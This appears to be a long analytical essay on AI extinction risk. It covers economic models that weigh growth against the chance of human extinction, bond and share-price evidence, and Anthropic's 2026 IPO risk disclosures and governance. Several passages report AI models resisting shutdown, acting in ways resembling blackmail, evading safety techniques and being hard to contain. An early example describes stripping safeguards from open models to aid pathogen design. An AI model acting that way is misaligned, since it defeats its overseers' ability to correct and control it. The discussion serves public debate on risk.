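Nielsen's complication is more serious because it concerns survival. He argues that the basic danger comes from the power a superintelligence would confer, whoever uses it. In his main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks an obedient system to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. The system might refuse, but militaries and others will want systems that don't, and people can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training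 made one open model much more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Such a system would be fully under someone's control while helping to kill everyone, including investors.

He also doubts that control and profit come in the order the priority claim requires. Training on human ratings began as alignment research, and it made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most quickly adopted consumer products in history. That success helped start the current race. Nielsen expects later alignment work to have the same effect, because customers and governments will pay for systems that behave well. He concludes, though he hopes he is wrong, that many alignment researchers at the two companies OpenAI and Anthropic have raised the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster.

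He is right that control would not be enough, and his example of the cultist shows why without relying on any theory about an AI's goals. His claim that alignment research does harm overall is much less certain, because it depends on how much the research speeds up the race compared with how much it reduces the chance of a takeover, and he estimates neither. He accepts that people have dealt with the dangers of thousands of earlier inventions as they arose, and that AI could help them do so again, but he doubts that institutions can keep up this time. He would therefore put more effort into governance and into defences outside the AI companies, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the invented example, some of the 9 extra points of risk would remain even if every developer had perfect control of its own systems, and an investor in the best-behaved developer would still be adding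 to that risk.

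## What economic models say about trading growth against extinction risk

### The value of a statistical life

To test whether control should come before profit, economists have to compare extra income with a chance that everyone dies. They usually do this with the value of a statistical life, which is the sum governments use to price small changes in the risk of death, not the price at which anyone would agree to die. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, and that is the value they put on a statistical life.

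US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when they write safety rules, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 the average American produces in a year. Jones compares this with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response, largely by limiting their activities. Jones admits there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount, but it shows that people will give up a lot to avoid a risk of that size.

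### Ten per cent growth against a chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2 per cent a year to 10 per cent but might kill everybody. How much risk is worth taking depends mainly on how much people gain from getting richer, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

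In Jones's simpler model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth having as long as v is below 10, because the expected loss, 1 per cent of v, is then smaller than the 10 per cent gain. If a life is worth $10 million and a typical adult has 40 years left, each year of life is worth $250,000, or about six times average consumption of $40,000. So v starts at about 6 and rises as people get richer.

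If γ is 1, v equals 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years, and the chance that everyone has died by then is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 per cent. That takes four and a half years, and the chance that everyone has died by then is 4 per cent.

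The 33 per cent figure is sensitive to the assumed annual risk. If the risk were 2 per cent a year instead of 1, AI would be worth using only while v was below 5. Since v is already 6, the best choice would be to stop using AI immediately, even with logarithmic utility.

Jones's fuller model has a single gamble at the start, in which AI kills everyone with probability δ. Let U be people's total future wellbeing, with later years counting for less. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − δ) × U(with AI) is greater than U(without AI), so the highest acceptable risk is

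δ* = 1 − U(without AI) ÷ U(with AI).

If γ is 2, a year of life at consumption c brings wellbeing of 7 − 1/c. This is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so the average American already has six sevenths of the most that consumption could ever provide. Jones reduces the weight of future years by 2 per cent annually, half of it for impatience (after allowing for births) and half for ordinary mortality. If consumption grows at a rate g, total wellbeing is

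U = 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ (0.02 + g).

With growth of 2 per cent, total wellbeing is 350 − 25, or 325. With growth of 10 per cent, it is 350 − 8.3, or 341.7. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. Even infinite consumption from the first day would only raise total wellbeing to 350 and the cutoff to 7.1 per cent.

Longer lives make much more difference. Suppose AI also cured enough diseases to halve the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Each future year would then count only 1.5 per cent less than the one before, total wellbeing would be 458, and the cutoff would rise to 29 per cent. Cancer and extinction both cost people years of life, so curing cancer can make up for a risk of extinction in a way that higher consumption cannot.

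| γ | Highest acceptable risk with 10% growth | With infinite consumption | With 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones's slides from August 2025 give the cutoff for a γ of 2 or 3 as "2% or less", but this is correct only for a γ of 3. With exactly logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to give the bottom two rows more weight.

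All of these cutoffs assume that people must either use a dangerous AI now or never use it. Jones mentions that it might be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk, and his equations can be used to estimate how much this matters. Suppose people waited ten years, with ordinary growth in the meantime, and the AI was then completely safe. If γ is 2 and AI halves mortality, waiting lowers total wellbeing from 458 to 431, which is as bad as a 5.8 per cent risk of extinction. So someone who would accept a 29 per cent risk if the alternative were no AI should accept no more than 5.8 per cent if the alternative were a ten-year wait. If AI doesn't reduce mortality, that limit is 1.6 per cent. Ten years of research might not make AI safe, but this result is the best support that Jones's model gives to the priority claim.

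People would also disagree about the gamble because some are richer than others. In the simpler model with a γ of 2, a person who consumes twice the average has a v of 13 and would stop AI immediately. A person who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5 and would let it run for about 11 years, accepting an 11 per cent risk of extinction. The people who decide may be unlike either. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing than the average person to take such gambles.

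### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much society should spend to make it less dangerous. The best amount is the one at which another dollar spent on safety does exactly as much good as another dollar of consumption. In symbols,

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, so the left side is safety spending relative to consumption. On the right, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, δ is the risk of extinction, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With a value of life of $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year, V is about 180. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious value for η, which means that spending 1 per cent more would cut a 1 per cent risk to 0.9999 per cent. Then

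0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

Safety would therefore deserve about 1.8 per cent of income even if money did very little to reduce the risk.

In the full model, η changes with the amount spent. The baseline assumes that the risk is 1 per cent over the next decade, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones calculates that it is best to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP. In 33.1 per cent of them it is zero, either because the risk is tiny or because spending reduces it too little.

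These results don't fit the $10 million value of life. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000. In return, the risk would fall by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The likely cause is a mix-up of units. The model treats a life as worth 180 times what a person consumes in a ten-year period, but $10 million is 180 times what a person consumes in one year. With this corrected, the best spending in the baseline is zero, and spending nothing would be best in far more of the simulations. The simple estimate shrinks too, because 1.8 per cent of one year's income, spread over a decade, is 0.18 per cent a year.

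The argument for spending a lot still holds if the risk is larger. With the correction, the right amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP if the risk is 10 per cent, and 8.3 per cent if it is 5 per cent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. He ends his slides with a much smaller figure, saying it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion.

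### Failures that come later

Jones assumes that AI either kills everyone at the start or never does. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for a delay. They use four probabilities:

- p₁, that AI able to do every economically valuable task arrives;
- p₂, that it then takes over the main decisions;
- p₃, that its goals are wrong from the start;
- p₄, that its goals start out right but it can't be corrected when circumstances change.

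The probability of doom is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄. If all four are 50 per cent, this comes to 12.5 per cent plus 6.25 per cent, or about 19 per cent.

Several of their scenarios start well. An AI might provide most of what people need but neglect something essential, such as breathable air, once it found a way to produce the rest without air. Pollution or other side effects of very fast growth might build up until they became lethal. Or the AI might stop working decades after people had forgotten how to run the economy without it.

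Growiec and Prettner assume that growth can't become explosive unless AI takes over, because slow human decisions would otherwise limit it. They compare growth of 1.75 per cent a year without a takeover with growth of up to 40 per cent with one. If they are right, investors can't have both human control and the largest returns. But people don't have to approve every decision to keep some control. They could let a system run a factory at full speed and still be able to shut it down, but the model doesn't include that arrangement.

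In their preferred case, with a γ of 1.5 and growth of 30 per cent, a planner acting for all of humanity would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 per cent. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. With a γ of 2, the acceptable immediate risk is about 0.001 per cent, thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9 per cent.

Most of that gap comes from the different values of life in the two models. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption relative to the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results are consistent with people initially consuming about 47,000 times that minimum. With a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. Their planner refuses almost any risk because it values a life at about 70 times the usual amount.

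This problem is much smaller when they ask how much consumption the planner would give up to avoid extinction, because there they use logarithmic utility, which makes a year of life worth about 11 times a year's consumption. To remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction, the planner would permanently give up 87.5 per cent of consumption. Because consumption in this scenario grows by 30 per cent a year, losing seven eighths of it sets people back by only about seven years. The first few years would still be terrible, since people would have to live on an eighth of what they consume now.

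Even if p₃ and p₄ were only 1 per cent each, the planner would give up about a quarter of consumption. By comparison, Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending could rise a great deal and still be too low, whatever the exact value placed on a life.

### What interest rates reveal

Someone has to choose a probability of extinction for each of these models, so it would help to know how likely investors think extinction is. Comparing the prices of two shares can't show this if extinction is equally likely whichever share does well, because the risk cancels out. The risk doesn't cancel out in an interest rate, which compares money now with money later.

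Under a standard rule that assumes logarithmic utility, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) roughly equals people's impatience plus expected growth plus the annual risk of extinction. If impatience is 1 per cent, expected growth is 2 per cent and there is no extinction risk, the rate is 3 per cent. Expected growth of 30 per cent would raise the rate to 31 per cent, because people who expect to be rich soon see little reason to save. With growth back at 2 per cent, a 5 per cent annual risk of extinction would make the rate 8 per cent. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) conclude that investors who expected AI to bring either rapid growth or extinction would push long-term real rates much higher.

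Chow and colleagues support the growth half of this argument with data on government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which show real interest rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, higher real rates have tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They found a similar link in 89 countries using forecasters' expectations of inflation. The bond evidence is limited because even the longest series, from Britain, begins in 1985 and contains fewer than two separate 20-year periods. They acknowledge that the data points are not independent.

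When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it. By March 2026, rates had still not risen as they predicted. *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a Mercatus Center interview recorded that month, covers why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

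News about AI even seems to push interest rates down. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner.

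Under the standard theory, the average release must have lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 percentage points. Both explanations are hard to believe. Good news about AI should hardly make investors expect less growth. And if each of 30 releases had lowered the chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1 points, investors must have initially put that chance at about 3 per cent a year.

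There are several other explanations:

- AI may enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer, so the bond buyers save more. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.
- The gains may go to wealthy households, which save a large share of their income and put some of it into bonds.
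- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubt that falling yields mean investors have become gloomier about growth.
- People who are less sure about the future may save more as a precaution.

Theory doesn't settle whether expecting advanced AI should raise or lower interest rates. In an earlier model, Maresca (2025) found that rates could rise well before any breakthrough, as households competed to build up wealth that would matter more once AI arrived. Andrews and Farboodi have good evidence that investors take AI seriously, since prices move in a market with no direct connection to it. But low rates don't show that investors think extinction is unlikely, and a sudden rise might only mean that they expect to get rich.

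### What share prices reveal

Share prices are an even weaker guide to extinction risk. In Chen's model, investors buy AI shares as insurance against AI taking their income. Let p be the chance in any year that AI makes a sudden leap, and ξ the chance that the leap kills everyone. Worlds in which people survive the leap count towards a share's price with a weight of p × (1 − ξ), while worlds in which everyone dies don't count, because nobody is left to collect a dividend.

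| Annual chance of a leap (p) | Chance the leap kills everyone (ξ) | Price of AI shares, in years of dividends | Price of other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 |

A one in five chance of extinction lowers the price of AI shares by 23 per cent and that of other shares by 10 per cent. The last two rows are almost the same because p × (1 − ξ) is 0.8 per cent in both. Nobody could therefore tell from share prices whether an investor fears extinction or merely thinks a leap is slightly less likely.

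AI agents wrote the whole paper except the preface and most of one appendix. In the preface, Chen admits that they reviewed the literature poorly and made minor mathematical errors, such as setting consumption after extinction to zero when leaving it undefined would be cleaner. However, the formula for other shares does give the prices in the table.

### Assumptions the models share

Jones describes the annual risks of 1 and 2 per cent in his simpler model as "completely made up", and Growiec and Prettner chose their own values for the four probabilities because no expert had estimated them. This matters less for the cutoffs, which are estimates of how much risk would be acceptable, not of how much there is. Given a cutoff of 4.9 per cent, Belrose and Pope, who put the risk at about 1 per cent, would accept it, while Yampolskiy, who puts it above 99 per cent, would not, and the model cannot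 be used to determine whose estimate is right.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life from people's choices about small risks, and the models apply it to large ones. A person who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death can't pay $10 million to avoid certain death. At a risk of 10 per cent, the same value implies that each person would pay $1 million, nearly 12 years of average output per person. The models partly account for this by assuming that each further dollar given up reduces well-being more than the last, but they still start from a value based on choices in which people gave up very little.

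That price also covers only a person's own death. Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each individual faces the same risk in both cases. He notes that many people feel extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner give an evolutionary reason for that feeling, that survivors can have children and replace the people who died, but extinction leaves no survivors. So the usual price may be too high for a risk as large as 10 per cent and too low for the loss of everybody at once, and the two errors would cancel out only by luck.

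Jones's 2025 paper leaves future generations out of its main results. Counting one future generation, the same size as the present one, raises the baseline spending from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of GDP. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, whether caring more about the future makes people more cautious depends on whether AI lengthens lives. With infinite consumption and a γ of 2, giving the future much more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if mortality stays the same. If AI halves mortality, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because later generations would live longer too.

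It is strange to accept a 91 per cent chance of killing everyone for the sake of future generations, and that figure again depends on having no option to wait. If a ten-year delay would make AI safe, the highest acceptable risk in the same equations falls to about 5 per cent, because ten years is a short time to someone who gives the distant future nearly as much weight as the present.

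## What AI companies tell investors, and how investors respond

US law requires a company that sells shares to the public to tell buyers about the risks, so an AI company selling shares has to put its view of AI's dangers in writing. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, before its first sale of shares to the public (its initial public offering, or IPO). In it, the company told buyers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

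### Anthropic's risk factors

A prospectus lists the threats to an investment as risk factors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of them in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which owns xAI. But length is a poor measure of danger. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, but also 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum. Companies going public commonly list many risks, as the IPO expert Jay Ritter noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026).

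The warnings themselves are more unusual. According to Mills and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic told investors that:

- AI models, including its own, have tried to resist shutdown and have behaved in ways resembling blackmail;
- its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result";
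- they do more and more of its research, including safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine;
- their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures;
- the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the cost of a catastrophe.

The warning about measurement fits METR's review, which doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Insurers are already declining to cover much smaller AI risks. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS argues that many American businesses effectively can't do anything they can't insure. A lack of insurance is a much weaker restraint when the risk is a catastrophe, because a company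 can't pay out more than it owns. Once the damage exceeds that amount, a larger catastrophe costs its shareholders nothing extra.

### What a risk factor is for

Companies use risk factors to tell buyers what might make the shares lose value. If a company leaves out something that a reasonable investor would consider important, buyers who lose money can sue the company, the directors who signed the filing and the banks that sold the shares. Companies therefore have a strong reason to mention every danger, but much less reason to estimate how likely each is.

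Measuring a risk by how much money investors could lose works for a lost customer or a fine, but not well for extinction. Buyers who sue over a misleading prospectus can't recover more than the offering price of their shares. Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each, so for the buyer of one share, bankruptcy and human extinction would both count as a loss of $83, though after extinction nobody would be left to claim it.

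Risk factors also leave out nearly all of the harm. Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion. If there were a 0.1 per cent chance that everyone would die, the expected financial loss to those who bought shares in the IPO would be about $81 million. If each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss to the world's 8 billion people would be $80 trillion, about a million times as much.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, objects that Anthropic presents even catastrophic harms as possible costs to itself. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else. His own register of AI harms has 103 entries, including one about a doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm. A public statement would be most useful for harms like these, which people can document.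 For extinction, it would at least cover the harm to the public, but the company would still have no reliable way to estimate the probability.

### Playing the danger down, or playing it up

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing understates the danger. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

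Anthropic's staff had been much blunter the month before. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. According to the website The State of AI, Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent.

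"Could pose" is mild next to these statements, since it would be equally true of a risk of one in a thousand or one in four. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that the concern exists within the company, and its lawyers would have had trouble defending any particular figure. But Mowshowitz is right about the tone. If the head of a chemical company thought its main plant had a 10 per cent chance of destroying the nearest city, people buying its shares would want to know that estimate.

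Other critics make the opposite complaint, that AI companies talk about doom to sell their products or hold back their rivals. Competitors and White House officials have accused Anthropic of exaggerating the risks to slow other companies down, according to Insurance Business' *Could AI actually escape human control?*. The State of AI says existential risk has helped Anthropic stand out as the safety-conscious company. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, calls the fears valid but wonders whether executives find it easier to discuss a future apocalypse than the problems AI causes now.

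Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge in "Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders?", another part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an executive's motives are not evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. The danger may be real even if talking about it is profitable, and people with nothing to sell were warning about it before these companies existed. They also think the companies more often play the danger down. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023, he included privacy and disinformation but not that threat.

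Motives can't settle whether AI is dangerous, but they do affect how much a company's own warning should count as evidence, because a warning is more convincing from someone who loses by giving it. By that standard, Coxon's resignation counts for more than a press release. The content of the warning also matters. A company may gain customers by saying that AI is powerful and dangerous in the wrong hands, but it is hard to see how it would gain many by admitting that it has no plan for controlling its own future products.

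### What investors said

Axios published *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* the week of Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings. Its reporters asked people who follow the market whether any of this bothered them. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating company S&P, said it did not, and that whether a company might end civilisation didn't necessarily come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on how much revenue these companies could earn, given how fast they had grown. He even thought the publicity was what a company would want while presenting its IPO to investors.

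Axios added that the danger might help AI companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against it. This makes sense for threats such as hacking, where a customer can use one AI system to find the flaws that another might exploit, but much less sense for loss of control, because if no company can control a superintelligence, customers can't protect themselves by buying another one.

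The investors who did see a risk worried about losses they would survive. Paul Kedrosky said some feared that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company and dilute everyone else's. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert, worried more about an operational failure like CrowdStrike's faulty update than about the end of humanity. Axios concluded that existential risk is hard to hedge, which is also why an individual investor may rationally ignore it.

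The four people's answers fit the distinction between a contained incident and a failure state, though four is too few to generalize from. Anthropic told investors it believed the market would reward reliable and trustworthy AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). That seems plausible for the kind of failure that worries Malek, because a company that avoids it keeps its customers. The market has no similar way to reward a company for making extinction less likely, since nearly all of the benefit goes to people who don't own its shares.

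### What happened to the shares

Anthropic sold its shares easily. *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) reported an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, during a sell-off in AI stocks. The company then charged $83. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

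Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, still 17 per cent above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

The extinction warning evidently didn't stop people from buying, but it's impossible to tell what effect it had on the price. Reuters described a draft of the prospectus in September, so investors had known about the warning for weeks before they bid.

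News about revenue had a more visible effect. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months, but growing more slowly than before. He estimates from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, that the news reduced the company's value by about 4 per cent, which would be $56 billion at a value of $1.4 trillion.

AI shares in general fell sharply that autumn. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5 per cent on 5 November, to about 12 per cent below its October record. Reuters gave three causes:

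- worries about how companies would finance their AI spending;
- doubts about whether the spending would pay off;
- fear that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres.

The first two causes would worry investors just as much if AI were perfectly safe. The third is political. Investors feared limits on data centres, not the race to superintelligence that those limits might slow. The index set its record in October, a month after the staff warnings, which suggests that the warnings did not cause the fall. They may still have made investors somewhat more nervous, but Reuters did not list a loss of control among the causes.

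### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI has published no equivalent list of risks. It filed confidentially for an IPO when investors valued it at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out going public in 2026. He said OpenAI had a lot to do on safety and alignment and was happy to do it as a private company (Berkowitz and Phifer, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, 2026). He also said everyone should agree not to "take actions that would risk losing control of the future to AI".

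That principle is very close to the claim that control should come before profit, but postponing an IPO is a weak way to act on it. Investors, who have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI by Garfinkle's account, must wait longer to sell their shares, but the company doesn't have to train its models any more slowly. The delay also means OpenAI doesn't yet have to publish its risk factors. Shelving a finished model would be a more direct sacrifice, and a headline in The Straits Times suggests that OpenAI had done this with one model over safety concerns.

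### Who could choose control over returns

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than its shareholders' profits. Anthropic explains on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors may therefore give up profit for safety, but they don't have to put safety first. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, so members of the public couldn't use it to stop the company if they thought it was endangering them.

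Anthropic also divides the votes in an unusual way.

| Group | Power | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No vote on general matters |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the rest of the board | Do not elect the Trust's directors |
| Other employees | Vote on certain limited matters | No vote on anything else through their special shares |
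| Ordinary shareholders | One vote per share on general matters | Cannot outvote the founders |

The Trust has five members, whose expertise includes AI safety and national security. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangement is designed to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. They could therefore elect directors who would accept a large loss for the sake of safety.

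Critics doubt that the Trust could win a serious dispute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish it, under terms the company had not published. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus filed later, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that its members look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. He expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to take over after that.

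Under these arrangements, ordinary shareholders at Anthropic can't elect a single director against the founders' wishes. If the founders and the Trust agreed to slow down, the people who bought shares in November couldn't vote them out. This weakens the common excuse that investors would force out the head of an AI company who stopped building, as Russell believes they would.

They would still have bills to pay. Mills reports that Anthropic has $750 billion in computing commitments, some of which require minimum payments whatever the demand, and says that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Anthropic would take about 11 years to bring in that much at the third quarter's rate of revenue, or about two years if revenue kept growing by 45 per cent a quarter. It doesn't owe the whole sum at once, but its commitments are much easier to meet if it grows very quickly. According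 to Mowshowitz, its core plan for that growth is to have AI improve AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Its contracts and competitors therefore put it under pressure to keep building, even if no shareholder can.

OpenAI likewise has a public benefit corporation controlled by a body with a mission, in its case a nonprofit. Its restructuring in October 2025 involved an agreement with state attorneys general. One observer told Fortune that OpenAI might ask to change the agreement if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price. An outside regulator would have to approve such a change, which is an advantage over a trust that a company's founders and staff can overrule.

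### Slowing down alone

In September, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow development of more powerful models. Altman and Elon Musk later backed the idea, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Amodei also warned that month that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months, Ortutay reports. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model.

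Anthropic has said it will let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its rivals do the same. But Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that the company will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. Anthropic told investors that frequent, overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". It also said that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety, and that the returns on safety spending were unclear. The Straits Times reports that in a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety.

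Anthropic has set this condition before. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public rules for when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, implied from the beginning that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet them. But *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that the policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced some of the policy's numerical limits with less exact ones, and SaferAI, which grades companies' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

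Anthropic can reasonably argue that if it stopped alone, it would only lose its place to a rival. Its rivals can make the same argument, so a promise to slow down if everyone else does is useful only if someone can get all the companies to agree.

On 24 November, soon after the IPO, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

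OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe. Anthropic is right about internal models, because one that writes the company's code and helps train its successors could do serious harm even if it had no customers. Its reply also leaves open the possibility of slowing down alone, which Mowshowitz didn't find in the prospectus. Axios didn't say how many employees it meant by "many", but these employees have seen the models, and their shares would probably be worth more if the companies released those models.

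### Rules that would bind everyone

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The signatories included Hinton, Russell and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as well as Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, according to Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*.

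In a poll the institute released with the letter, 64 per cent of American adults agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported unregulated development of advanced AI. Tegmark, the institute's president, overstated the result when he said it meant that 95 per cent of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence, because a person can want some regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first. The 64 per cent figure is a better guide to public opinion.

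The letter's condition would be hard to meet. Scientists' estimates of extinction risk range from about 1 per cent to more than 99 per cent, which is nowhere near a consensus, so the ban might last for decades. Its supporters would probably consider that a reason to wait. The larger weakness is that nobody is obliged to follow the letter.

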